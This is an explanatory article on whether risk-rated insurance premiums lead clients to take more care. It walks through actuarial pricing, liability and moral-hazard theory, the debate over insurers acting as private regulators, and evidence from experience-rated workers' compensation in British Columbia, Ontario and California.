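# Whether Risk-Rated Insurance Premiums Improve Safety Behavior

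## How insurers set premiums and how a premium could change behavior

A risk-rated insurance premium varies with the insurer's estimate of the individual client's risk. Insurers price this way for commercial reasons, since a company that charges everybody the same will lose its safest clients to a rival that charges them less. Economists, lawyers and governments are interested because charging careful clients less may encourage more clients to be careful, in which case insurers do some of the work of a safety regulator. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two legal scholars who summarized this argument for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, liken such premiums to a tax on dangerous conduct. The insurer sets how much each precaution lowers the premium, and the client decides whether the precaution is worth taking.

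Insurers have priced risk this way for decades in workplaces, on roads and at nuclear plants. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for extending insurers' role to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Trout works for a start-up that sells insurance services in that field. Whether any of this makes people safer is still disputed, because insurance also gives clients less reason to prevent losses they will not bear, a tendency economists call moral hazard.

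### From expected loss to premium

If a factory has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would cost $1 million, its expected loss is $20,000 a year (2% × $1 million). An insurer could not stay in business charging only that. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), which US actuaries (the specialists who price insurance) still use for regulated rates, a premium must also cover the costs of settling claims and running the company, plus the cost of capital.

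The least obvious item in the premium is the return on capital. An insurer with a hundred such factories expects two fires a year, but some years will have five. Investors put up money to cover the bad years, and they want a return on it. In the worked example in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*, they put up $1 for every $2 of premium and want 12% a year after tax. With tax at 30%, the insurer needs to earn 8.6% of the premium before tax to provide that return. Interest on the capital provides 2.5%, so the premium has to supply the remaining 6.1%.

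The same textbook puts the pieces together in one equation:

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{expected claims} + \text{fixed expenses}}{1 - \text{variable expense rate} - \text{profit rate}}$$

Variable expenses, such as sales commissions, grow with the premium, so they are in the denominator. With $1,000 of fixed expenses, a variable expense rate of 25% and a profit rate of 6.1%, the factory's premium is $21,000 / 0.689, or about $30,500. The insurer expects to pay out $20,000 of that in claims, which is a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 66%.

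Suppose sprinklers would halve the chance of a fire. Expected claims would fall by $10,000. If the insurer repriced in full, the premium would fall by about $14,500, because commissions and profit would shrink too. That $14,500 a year is the entire financial incentive to install sprinklers. Whether it would pay for them depends on what they cost and how long they last.

Insurers have little room for discounts that lower claims do not offset. S&P Global (2026) calculated that claims and expenses took just under 93 cents of every premium dollar at US property and casualty insurers even in 2025, their best year since 2006.

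Insurers charge more to cover a rare, very large loss than a smaller, more likely one with the same expected loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $20 million explosion, for example, has the same $20,000 expected loss as the fire. The Casualty Actuarial Society calls for a charge for random variation and another for systematic error in the estimate. One common rule adds a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, to the expected loss. With a fraction of 5%, the fire costs about $27,000 to insure before expenses and the explosion about $51,600, more than half of which is the charge for uncertainty.

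### What the insurer bases the price on

The crudest method is a flat premium, where every client in a class pays the same rate multiplied by some measure of size, such as payroll or floor area. A flat rate gives a bakery no reason to make its ovens safer, but it does make a bigger bakery more expensive to insure than a small one. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a premium that ignores precautions will restrain a risky activity, as long as it grows with the amount of the activity and insurers get the overall level roughly right.

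Experience rating adjusts a client's premium based on that client's past claims. *Individual Risk Rating* (Sherwood, 2001), a chapter in a textbook for actuaries, describes the usual method as a weighted average of the client's own claims and the average for the client's class. The weight on the client's own record, called its credibility, depends on how well that record predicts future costs. For example, if the class averages $20,000 a year in claims, the client averaged $40,000, and the client's record gets a weight of 30%, the insurer bases the premium on $26,000. The record usually covers two to five years, and many plans cap how much of any single loss counts, so that one freak accident does not lead to a ruinous premium.

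Basing premiums on past claims works tolerably for a firm with dozens of minor injuries a year, but an insurer learns almost nothing from it about the factory's fire risk. The factory has a 90% chance of going five years without a fire if it has no sprinklers and a 95% chance if it does, so a clean record barely distinguishes a careful owner from a careless one.

Practice-based rating, which actuaries call schedule rating, bases premiums on the precautions a client takes before any loss occurs. Its main advantage is that a client can earn the discount at once, whatever its history. The size of the incentive depends on the plan's details, and Sherwood describes two plans that differ widely. A standard 1997 plan for business liability insurance allowed adjustments of up to 25% either way, but only 2% for a safety program, or $600 on a $30,000 premium. A plan for roller-skating rinks gave up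 to 40% off. A rink earned 10% for floor supervision if it had one supervisor for every 200 skaters at all times, put supervisors in distinctive uniforms, trained them from a written program and held a safety meeting every quarter. A rink that met only some of these conditions got none of the 10%. Auditors could check all of them, including by surprise visit.

When the criteria are more subjective, discounts may not match the risk. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *2025 Schedule Rating Analysis of Experience* (2025) covers workers' compensation policies from 2006 to 2022. Discounts averaged 24%, but a discount of about 1% would have brought those employers' loss ratio level with that of employers outside the scheme. Surcharges, generally 20% to 25%, were close to what the claims justified. So insurers could identify the bad risks but were far too generous to the employers they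 gave discounts. Where a business already has experience rating, state rules bar insurers from basing these adjustments on measured loss-producing characteristics. The discounts were therefore never purely a reward for safety, and they look at least as much like a way of competing for customers.

The remaining method is to price from a modeled scenario. An actuary who finds a once-in-20-years storm in a five-year record replaces that storm's losses with a long-run average, often taken from a catastrophe model, which is a simulation of rare disasters built by specialists. With a model of how losses occur, insurers can in principle offer a discount for a precaution before claims data show whether it works, though the discount will only be as accurate as the model.

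### What the policy leaves with the client

Insurers rarely cover a whole loss. The client pays the first part of each loss under a deductible, a share of the whole loss under coinsurance, and anything above the policy's limit. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, treat these terms as ways to reduce moral hazard, since a client who could still lose money has a reason to take care. Exclusions remove named kinds of loss from coverage altogether. For example, most general liability policies exclude harm that the client expected or intended.

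Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier clients to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If factories with and without sprinklers pay the same premium, the policy is a bargain for the riskier owners, while the safer owners get a poor deal and may buy less cover or none. The insurer is left with the worse risks and has to raise its price. Insurers use risk-rated premiums partly to guard against this, and would use them even if no client ever changed its behavior.

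Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which passes part of their losses to other companies. They buy it mostly to protect themselves against a very large loss or many losses at once, and they include its cost in the client's premium.

Everything so far applies to property insurance, which pays for the client's own losses. Liability insurance pays other people whom the client has harmed, when the client is legally responsible. The difference matters for safety because a fire causes a factory owner many losses that no policy covers, which gives the owner reason to prevent fires even when insured. A firm that injures strangers may bear the consequences mainly through court judgments, and it bears even less if it can't pay a judgment in full.

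Trout points out that a client can also reduce its liability without preventing any accidents, by destroying the records of its own negligence. Insurers have the same incentive. By Trout's account, some cyber insurers supply lawyers who keep the client that suffered a breach from learning what outside investigators found, because the findings might be used as evidence against it.

Liability insurers, however, often examine the source of a danger more closely than other insurers do. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the insurers that might pay when a consumer product injures someone. The manufacturer's liability insurer studies the design, the quality controls and the suppliers' parts. The injured person's health insurer ordinarily neither asks which products its customers buy nor charges them more for buying dangerous ones.

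### Levers other than price

An insurer can refuse to cover a client or require a precaution as a condition of coverage. If it refuses to cover factories without sprinklers, for example, factories may install them to get insured rather than to get a lower premium. Much of the evidence on insurance and safety mixes the effects of these requirements with the effects of premiums, which makes it hard to attribute safety improvements to price.

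Insurers also inspect and advise. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill was built, and workers' compensation insurers coach employers on laying out a workplace and training staff. Once the client has paid, the insurer keeps whatever it saves when losses are prevented, at least until the policy comes up for renewal. Baker and Swedloff add that insurers, unlike consultants, in effect guarantee their advice, because they pay for a covered loss even if the advice was bad. Insurers can also refuse a claim or cancel the policy when they discover that a client lied on the application, so they don't have to check every answer in advance.

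Some of insurers' safety work extends beyond individual clients. US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Many fire codes began as insurers' standards.

### From a lower price to less harm

For a risk-rated premium itself to improve safety, five things have to happen in order:

1. The insurer observes something about the client that predicts losses.
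2. The premium moves with what the insurer observes.
3. The client notices, and knows what would bring the premium down.
4. The client takes a real precaution in response.
5. Harm falls.

If any step between setting a premium and changing behavior fails, the effect is lost. Insurance for company directors and officers, which pays when shareholders sue, shows how this can happen even where insurers are free to set their own prices. Baker and Swedloff report that these insurers work hard to price by risk, but the differences they charge are small compared with the sums at stake, and they give no discount for specific precautions. Clients did not seem to want safety advice either. One veteran of the business recalled preparing detailed safety recommendations for a customer, who sent them back and did not want them on file. Baker and Swedloff relay the explanation that executives buy this insurance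 with shareholders' money and would rather not have an insurer monitoring them.

Clients can also fail to notice a difference in premium, or have no reason to respond to it. Sherwood warns that a rating plan will probably motivate nobody unless it makes a material difference to cost, and that in a large organization much depends on whether the managers who could prevent losses receive any of the saving. Premiums also move with the market, for reasons unrelated to a client's safety. The *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a review from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes a softening market for commercial property insurance in 2025 while liability lines stayed firm, partly because of very large jury awards. When a factory's premium falls because the market has softened, the owner can't tell from the drop whether installing sprinklers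 would lower the premium.

Evidence most often misleads at the last step, from precaution to less harm. Suppose an insurer introduces a sprinkler discount and finds a year later that the factories receiving it file half as many claims as the rest. Any of three explanations could fit this result. The discount may have prevented harm by leading owners to install sprinklers. The owners who took the discount may already have had sprinklers, in which case the insurer sorted its clients without preventing any harm. Or owners who feared losing the discount may have paid for small fires themselves without reporting them.

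An insurer's claims data alone cannot show whether claims fell because clients became safer, because safer clients signed up, or because clients reported fewer harms. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can follow the same clients before and after a price change, compare them with similar clients whose price did not change, and count harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths. Selection and prevention can also occur together. Trout cites a US study of car insurance in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted then became about 30% safer. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have wrongly counted the initial difference between them as an effect of the program.

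A risk-rated premium may make a client more careful than a flat premium would, but less careful than if it had no insurance and bore the whole loss itself. Skeptics of "regulation by insurance" think this is the usual result, with insurers mostly offsetting carelessness that insurance itself caused. Trout grants that they have a point, but expects insurance to do better than that where clients had too little reason to take care even without insurance, as when a fire would spread to neighbors whose losses the owner never has to pay.

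## When a premium difference is large enough to pay for precautions

A client that cares only about money buys a precaution if it costs less than it saves. Insurance splits the saving in two, because some of the losses a precaution prevents would have fallen on the insurer and the rest on the client:

$$\text{cost of precaution} < \text{premium saving} + \text{fall in expected losses the client still bears}$$

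The last term includes deductibles, harm above the policy's limit, excluded losses, and losses that no policy pays for, such as the business of customers who leave after an accident.

Suppose a client has expected losses of $100,000 a year, and a precaution costing $40,000 a year would cut them to $50,000. The precaution saves $10,000 a year more than it costs, but whether the client buys it depends on how much of the $50,000 fall in expected claims the insurer takes off the premium. In the table, "pass-through" means this share.

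| Arrangement | Premium saving | Fall in losses the client bears | Does the client buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $0 | No |
| Full cover, full pass-through | $50,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Full cover, half pass-through | $25,000 | $0 | No |

This client will keep refusing the precaution until the insurer passes through 80% of the fall in expected losses, so passing through half has no effect. Leaving part of each loss with the client helps, but a small share is not enough. If the client bears 20% of every loss and the insurer passes through half of its own saving, the client gains $10,000 from lower losses of its own and $20,000 from the lower premium, which is $10,000 short of the $40,000 it needs. With the same pass-through, it would have to bear 60% of every loss to gain $40,000.

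These figures leave out the insurer's expenses and profit, which would make each discount larger. At the rates used earlier for the factory, the client would save about $72,600 a year with full pass-through and about $36,300 with half, so the precautions would still pay for themselves only with full pass-through. That could change if the $40,000 were a one-off cost instead of an annual one. If it paid for equipment that lasts ten years, half pass-through would repay the client in less than two years, but the client would have to trust the insurer to keep offering the discount.

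The same precaution also costs some clients less than others. A client that could take it for $20,000 would do so even if the insurer passed on only half the expected savings in claims through a lower premium. A weak average response to a discount therefore doesn't by itself show whether clients ignored the discount or whether it was too small for most of them.

Even full pass-through only restores the choice this client would have made without insurance. Insurance can improve on that choice only if the client's incentives were already flawed.

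### What the insurer can observe

Economists' standard account of these incentives comes from *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His later, more accessible *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) starts with someone who may harm strangers and must pay for any harm, even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability. The model assumes that victims always sue, that the injurer can always pay, and that insurers set premiums exactly equal to expected claims.

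If $x$ is spending on care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident at that level of care and $h$ the harm, the best level of care for society minimizes

$$x + p(x)h$$

Suppose a demolition contractor has a 10% chance on each job of doing $100,000 of damage to neighboring property, and a $1,000 precaution would lower the chance to 7%. Expected harm falls by $3,000, so the precaution is worth taking.

When the insurer can observe care, the premium for full cover is $p(x)h$. The contractor pays for both care and the premium, so minimizing its own total cost also minimizes society's. Here the precaution lowers the premium from $10,000 to $7,000, and the contractor takes it. Shavell adds that an insurer that can check care only after an accident can get the same result by replacing the discount with a policy condition that denies payment to clients who skipped the agreed precaution.

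When the insurer can't observe care, full cover removes the contractor's reason to take any, so the insurer charges $10,000. Shavell's solution is partial cover. If the policy pays only $60,000, the contractor would lose $40,000 in an accident. The precaution lowers that expected loss by $1,200 (3% of $40,000), which is more than the $1,000 it costs. The insurer can therefore count on a 7% risk without inspecting anything, and charges $4,200. In Shavell's example, the partial policy is worth about $1,800 more than the full one to a client with $150,000 and a moderate dislike of risk, so the client would choose it without being required to.

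Partial cover works less well for expensive precautions. If this precaution cost $2,500, it would still be worth taking, but a contractor that weighed only the expected cost would pay for it only if it had to bear more than $83,000 of a $100,000 loss. Many policyholders would rather pay the higher premium than carry that much risk. Shavell finds that care therefore tends to fall short of the ideal when insurers can't observe it.

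Shavell nevertheless concludes that the state should neither forbid nor require liability insurance under these assumptions. Victims receive full compensation either way, and the contractor pays for its own carelessness through the premium. That conclusion depends heavily on the injurer always paying in full.

### Taking more care and doing less

A contractor can also cause less damage by taking fewer jobs. Shavell separates the level of care, meaning the precautions taken each time, from the level of activity, meaning how often someone does the dangerous thing. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the condition for the second. If $b(z)$ is the benefit from doing something $z$ times, the activity should expand until the benefit of one more time just equals its full cost:

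$$b'(z) = x^* + p(x^*)h$$

where $x^*$ is the best level of care. For the contractor, a job done carefully costs $1,000 in precautions and $7,000 in expected damage. A job worth $5,000 to the contractor before those costs should not go ahead. Under strict liability with risk-rated cover it won't, because the contractor faces the whole $8,000.

Most accident law instead uses a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. A careful contractor then faces only the $1,000, takes the $5,000 job, and leaves the neighbors with $7,000 of expected damage. Insurance does little to correct this, because the insurer charges for the contractor's liability and a careful contractor has hardly any.

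Insurance doesn't obviously weaken the negligence rule either. In Shavell's example, a precaution costs $1,000 and insurance that covered deliberately skipping it would cost $10,000, so nobody would buy the insurance to avoid taking the precaution. People buy liability insurance under this rule because courts make mistakes and firms can't prevent every lapse by their employees.

Insurers can usually measure how much policyholders do more easily than how careful they are, because miles driven and gallons shipped leave records. If the demolition insurer sells full coverage and can only count jobs, it will charge $10,000 for each. The contractor will take no precautions but will turn down every job worth less than $10,000. Total damage may well fall while each remaining job is as dangerous as before. Anyone measuring whether premiums improve safety therefore has to specify whether they mean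 total harm or harm per job.

### Clients that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to strangers. Expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. A precaution that halved the chance would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year, but it would save the firm only $500,000, and the firm would refuse to pay more than that for it.

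If the firm has liability insurance with a $1 billion limit, its premium before expenses is $10 million a year, falling to $5 million if it takes the precaution and the insurer reprices in full. The firm still has only $100 million to lose, but its premium reflects harm it could not pay for itself. It would therefore spend up to $5 million a year on the precaution, the precaution's full value.

This works only if the limit is high. With a $100 million limit, the precaution saves the firm $500,000 in premium and $500,000 in its own expected loss, for a total of $1 million. With a $500 million limit, it saves $3 million. The firm's incentive to take the precaution reaches $5 million only when the limit and the firm's assets together cover the whole $1 billion.

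But the firm has little reason to buy such a policy. It would pay $10 million a year to remove an expected loss of $1 million, and the other $9 million would cover harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. A smaller policy is no more attractive, because a $1 billion accident would still bankrupt the firm. Because the firm has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause, it has less reason both to take care and to buy insurance, which is why the usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory.

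Whether requiring insurance helps again depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell shows that requiring full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care and price it. If they can't, the requirement makes care worse, because a firm with full cover at a fixed price loses even the $500,000 incentive it had. Forbidding insurance could then be the better policy. A requirement could still help, though, because the firm must pay the premium to carry on the activity at all. A firm that earns $4 million a year from the dangerous business would give it up rather than pay $10 million to insure it.

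Limited assets can make precautions cheaper for a firm, because its victims could have taken the money it spends on safety if an accident had bankrupted it. Trout, who reviews this literature, notes that this effect matters less when accidents are rarer. At a 1% chance of an accident, a dollar of precaution still costs the firm about 99 cents.

The other, more serious qualification is that a firm may escape liability because victims can't prove who harmed them or can't afford to sue. If the firm in the example would be held liable only half the time, an accurate premium would be $5 million, and halving the risk would save $2.5 million instead of $5 million. Requiring insurance doesn't close this gap, because insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the same objection to a draft California report on AI policy, which they read as wrongly suggesting that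 insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

### Whether insurers act as private regulators

Shavell's models show what insurers could achieve if they observed enough about risk and priced it accurately. Legal scholars disagree about how often real insurers do this. Ben-Shahar and Logue gave the best-known optimistic answer in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law review article behind their Cato Institute summary. They argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than government, because insurers have better information and competition makes it costly to use that information badly. An insurer that misjudges a risk also pays for the resulting accidents, which a government agency does not.

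They also think prices work better than government standards, which require the same precaution of everyone. In the earlier example, a client that could take the precaution for $40,000 would rightly do so, and one that would have to spend $70,000 would rightly decline.

The premise about information is only partly secure. In the Cato Institute version, Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that clients know which precautions they have taken, but claim that insurers know better how much each precaution helps. That claim is believable for a homeowner considering sprinklers, since the insurer has seen thousands of fires and the homeowner perhaps none, but less so for a client that understands its own technology better than anyone else does. An insurer must know both which precautions a client has taken and how much each one helps before it can price care the way Shavell's model requires.

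Competition can also work against safety, because a generous discount wins clients whether or not they have earned it, as the Pennsylvania discounts suggest. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further, arguing that insurers profit together from high risks and might lobby to keep them high, since a profit margin of 6% brings in less money when premiums shrink. But any single insurer still gains by reducing risk and charging less than its rivals, so the worry applies mainly where insurers can act together. Even then, they don't always want more danger, as car insurers showed by lobbying for airbags.

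The most direct evidence on premiums in Ben-Shahar and Logue's article comes from underground fuel tanks. When a change in the law moved tank owners from government clean-up funds to private insurance with risk-rated premiums, accidents fell by more than 20%. By one estimate, Michigan avoided 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs. This is good evidence that risk-rated cover prevents accidents better than cover priced with little regard to risk. It doesn't show that the tanks became safer than they would have been with no cover at all.

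That distinction is central to the skeptics' case as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the legal scholars Trout cites for it, made it in 2022. They describe insurers' steps against moral hazard as damage control rather than regulation. For example, moving the client with the $40,000 precaution from a flat premium to full pass-through halves its expected losses, and the insurer could truthfully report that its discount did this. But the client would have bought the precaution if it had no insurance.

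Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers rarely go beyond damage control because they face too many obstacles. According to Trout, this side of the debate points to failures such as insurers underpricing to win market share, not coordinating with one another, and helping clients avoid liability through box-ticking. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since applied the argument to AI, drawing on cyber insurance, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

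The damage-control argument is correct for a client that would otherwise bear its whole loss, but it is much weaker for the firm worth $100 million. Without insurance, that firm would spend no more than $500,000 to prevent $5 million of expected harm, so an insurer doesn't need to price risk very accurately to improve on that. Tank owners may be more like this firm, since Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that companies often have too little capital to pay for the pollution they cause.

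### Trout's two questions

Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking what, if anything, was wrong with the client's incentives before it bought insurance, and then whether insurers will make the effort to correct the problem. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. If the client's incentives were sound to begin with, insurers can at best offset that moral hazard.

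Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain if governments relied more on AI insurance. The company did not fund the research, and Trout completed it before joining. Readers can check the framework without trusting Trout, since most of it follows from the condition at the start of this section.

Trout lists having too few assets as one of several distortions. A firm that expects a government rescue has the same problem, because the rescue caps what it can lose. Overconfident managers may treat a 1% risk as zero, and an insurer that charges for that risk makes them take it into account. Some precautions also benefit people other than the buyer. A hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing others, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often gave 20% discounts for fitting one. The larger an insurer's share of the cars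 in a city, the more of that wider benefit it receives.

Trout expects insurers to matter less when the people at risk are the client's own customers. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the manufacturer already has a reason to improve it. In Shavell's model, if customers judge each firm's risk correctly, firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a firm can't charge more for being safer, so it takes no care unless the law makes it pay for the harm it causes. Insurers therefore have the most room to improve safety where an accident would hurt strangers, or where buyers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

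The weaker a client's incentive to take a precaution without insurance, the less of the saving an insurer must pass through in the premium to match that incentive. If a solvent client buys full cover, the insurer must pass through the whole saving. For the firm that could cause $1 billion of harm, passing through 10% of the $5 million saving would match its original incentive, and passing through half would give it five times that incentive. Insurers often price precautions badly, as skeptics say, but even bad pricing can improve on such a firm's incentive without insurance.

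Several of these distortions also make clients less willing to buy insurance. A firm that has few assets or expects a rescue doesn't want to pay for harm that it could leave its victims to bear. Managers who think an accident is impossible will consider any premium too high. Insurance could therefore do the most good among the clients who are least likely to buy it voluntarily.

Trout's second question is whether insurers will work to reduce their clients' risks. The answer depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Trout is most hopeful about rare catastrophes, even though they provide the least claims data. Trout argues that pooling many clients doesn't make such losses predictable, and that volatile losses force an insurer to hold more capital. An insurer that covers them therefore has strong reasons to model how they might happen, monitor its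 clients and insist on safeguards.

An insurer can also control its losses by excluding catastrophes or setting a low limit, and both are much cheaper than inspecting a client's safety practices. Trout expects insurers left to themselves to do this with catastrophic AI risks, and so favors a carefully designed insurance mandate if the industry doesn't organize cover itself. Trout doesn't estimate how large the effect of insurance would be, and bases the list of distortions mainly on theory. The theory gives good reasons to look for safety gains among clients who had too little to lose, but only the record of actual insurance markets can show whether insurers achieved them.

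## Workers' compensation: premiums based on past injuries

Workers' compensation insurance pays for the treatment of people injured at work and replaces part of their wages, regardless of who was at fault. It also supports the families of workers who die. Most North American employers have to take part, and they pay a rate per $100 of payroll that depends on their line of business. In an example from *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide from the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), a roofing company pays $63.17 per $100 of roofers' wages and $0.75 per $100 of clerks' wages.

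The insurer then multiplies that premium by the employer's experience modifier, which compares the employer's past injuries with the average for similar employers. A modifier of 1.25 turns a $100,000 premium into $125,000, and a modifier of 0.75 cuts it to $75,000. The council calculates modifiers for employers in most US states. In 2019 about 740,000 employers qualified for a modifier, according to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020).

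Employers that qualify for premiums based on past injuries can't opt out. This makes the scheme useful for research, because a fall in claims can't simply be due to careful employers signing up. But employers can still report fewer injuries without preventing any, and most of the dispute about this evidence is over how often they do this.

### How the modifier works

In its simplest form, the modifier is the employer's actual losses over three years divided by the losses of an average employer with the same payroll in the same industry. For a small firm, though, that ratio depends mostly on luck, since a single injury can cost several times the firm's annual premium.

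Actuaries give more weight, called credibility, to the records of larger employers. They also count the first part of each injury's cost (the primary loss) more heavily than the rest (the excess loss), because the number of injuries predicts future costs better than the cost of any one injury. NCCI expects an employer that had ten $5,000 injuries to cost more in future than a similar employer that had one $50,000 injury, because any of the ten accidents could have turned out worse.

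Washington, one of four states that run their own monopoly schemes, has a formula that shows the weighting clearly. In the version that the Washington State Legislature publishes, the modifier is

$$M = \frac{Z_pA_p + (1-Z_p)E_p + Z_eA_e + (1-Z_e)E_e}{E_p + E_e}$$

where $A$ is the employer's actual losses, $E$ its expected losses, $Z$ the credibility of its record, and the subscripts mark primary and excess losses. An injury that costs up to about $28,000 is all primary. About $48,000 of a $90,000 injury is. For the smallest employers, credibility is 12% for primary losses and 7% for excess losses. For employers with expected losses above about $2.6 million over three years, it is 100% and 86%.

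Suppose a bakery and a warehouse operator both have injuries that cost twice what the state expected. Each injury costs $20,000 and keeps someone off work, and 45% of each firm's expected losses are primary.

| | Bakery | Warehouse operator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses over three years | $10,000 | $3 million |
| Actual losses | $20,000 (1 injury) | $6 million (300 injuries) |
| Credibility, primary and excess | 21% and 7% | 100% and 86% |
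| Modifier | 1.29 | 2.08 |

For the bakery, the numerator is 21% of $20,000, plus 79% of the $4,500 in expected primary losses, plus 93% of the $5,500 in expected excess losses. The total is $12,870, which divided by $10,000 gives 1.29. With no injuries, the bakery would get 0.87, so its largest possible discount is 13%. For the warehouse operator, the numerator is the full $6 million plus 14% of $1.65 million, or $6.23 million.

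Credibility also determines how much of the insurer's saving from a prevented injury goes to the employer. Each injury counts toward three successive annual modifiers. Leaving aside expenses and changes in payroll, the bakery repays $4,200 of its $20,000 injury through higher premiums over those three years (21% pass-through), and the warehouse operator repays the full $20,000 for each of its injuries (100% pass-through). The bakery could therefore easily lose money on a precaution that would pay for itself at the warehouse.

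Employers pay the smallest share of the cost of the most harmful injuries, because Washington counts at most $398,730 of any one injury when it calculates the modifier. A permanent disability that costs $2 million therefore affects the modifier no more than one that costs $500,000. The warehouse operator would repay about $352,000 of the $2 million, and the bakery at most $37,000. The cap is sensible if the aim is to predict future claims, because one catastrophic injury is largely bad luck.

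NCCI's formula has a sharper split between primary and excess losses. The split point was $18,000 in most states in 2021, and the North Carolina Rate Bureau has used $25,500 since April 2025. The formula also adds a fixed amount to the numerator and denominator so that no single loss moves the modifier too far. In NCCI's worked example, an employer's injuries cost 43% less than expected ($100,569 against $176,190), but the employer still gets a modifier of 1.00, which means no discount, because it had too many low-cost injuries.

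An employer that becomes safer also has to wait for its premium to fall. The modifier for January 2021 uses the policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It leaves out 2020 because insurers need time to work out what each year's injuries will cost. An employer that became safer in January 2020 would see the first effect on its premium in January 2022 and the full effect in January 2024.

### Whether claims fall

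Early researchers couldn't observe individual employers' modifiers, so they used firm size as a stand-in, because larger firms' premiums follow their own records more closely. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, studied the effect of raising injury benefits. Higher benefits give workers more reason to claim, but they also make each injury more expensive for an employer whose premium depends on its claims. If premiums influence safety, higher benefits should therefore raise injury rates less at large firms than at small ones. Data from 25 US manufacturing industries for 1972 to 1979 fitted this prediction for injuries overall, but the evidence was weaker for injuries that caused lost workdays, which employers find harder to hide.

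The Canadian province of British Columbia provided a more direct test in 1986, when it began extending experience rating to nearly all employers. A firm whose injuries cost 20% more than its industry's average, relative to payroll, now paid a 20% higher premium. The adjustment was capped at 33% in either direction, so an employer whose industry paid $3 per $100 of payroll would pay between $2 and $4. A firm already at the upper limit paid nothing extra for its next injury. The program covered firms of every size, but it halved the adjustment for new firms and those with very small payrolls.

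Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, followed 4,293 of these firms from 1983 to 1992. They estimated that total claims fell by 8.1% in the industry-level analysis and by 21.4% in the firm-level analysis. They trust the lower figure more because the province kept no employment records. Each firm's workforce had to be estimated from average wages in its industry, which made the firm-level results look more precise than they were.

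The 8.1% fall came entirely from less serious injuries. Claims for medical care alone fell by 8.3% and claims for short-term disability by 8.5%, while claims for long-term disability rose by 33.3%. Long-term claims were rare, at about 1.3 of the 126 claims per 1,000 workers each year, but they cost $30,000 each on average. At average costs, the fall in less serious claims would save about $10,000 a year per 1,000 workers, and the rise in long-term claims would add about $13,000. Campolieti and colleagues found no statistically significant change in total costs.

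The study also had no proper comparison group. All but 412 of the firms joined the scheme in 1987, so other changes in British Columbia's workplaces around that time could have affected the results. The model adjusted for unemployment, wages, benefits and payroll, but it couldn't adjust for every change in safety practice or regulation.

In 2004, Ontario made premiums depend much more on each firm's claims. In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (2013), Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues studied 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found that the change was associated with lower rates on all seven of their measures, including lost-time claims, permanent impairments and days on benefits. These rates were already following a long-term trend, so it is hard to say how much the new premiums contributed. In some periods, the link with premiums held for only some kinds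 of claim, which Tompa and colleagues took as a sign that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

The timing of the adjustment seems to matter too. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016) describes a comparison of 13,000 organizations in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia over five years. Ontario charged every firm its industry's rate, then issued rebates and surcharges at the end of the year, some of them large. British Columbia adjusted its premiums gradually. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. Emile Tompa, who led the study, suggested that gradual adjustment may give firms less reason to suppress costs for a year, but also less reason to pay for expensive safety improvements.

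### The California threshold

California gives modifiers only to employers above a certain size, so researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with similar firms just below it. This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, because a general fall in injuries would affect both groups.

*Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) compared firms that received a modifier for the first time with firms that stayed unrated, using about 380,000 observations of employers paying premiums of around $8,000 a year. By the third year, the newly rated firms' injuries and costs were 8% to 16% lower than they would otherwise have been, depending on the statistical model. A related RAND study estimated that losses fell by 6% to 9%. A California state commission cited that study in 2014 when it recommended giving modifiers to more small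 businesses, the trade publication WorkCompCentral reported.

The same researchers tested whether insurers would charge small employers for their injuries when state rules didn't require it. A $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised an unrated employer's premium by about 0.5% and a rated employer's by about 16%. Nearly all of the link between a small employer's injuries and its premium came from state rules rather than competition among insurers.

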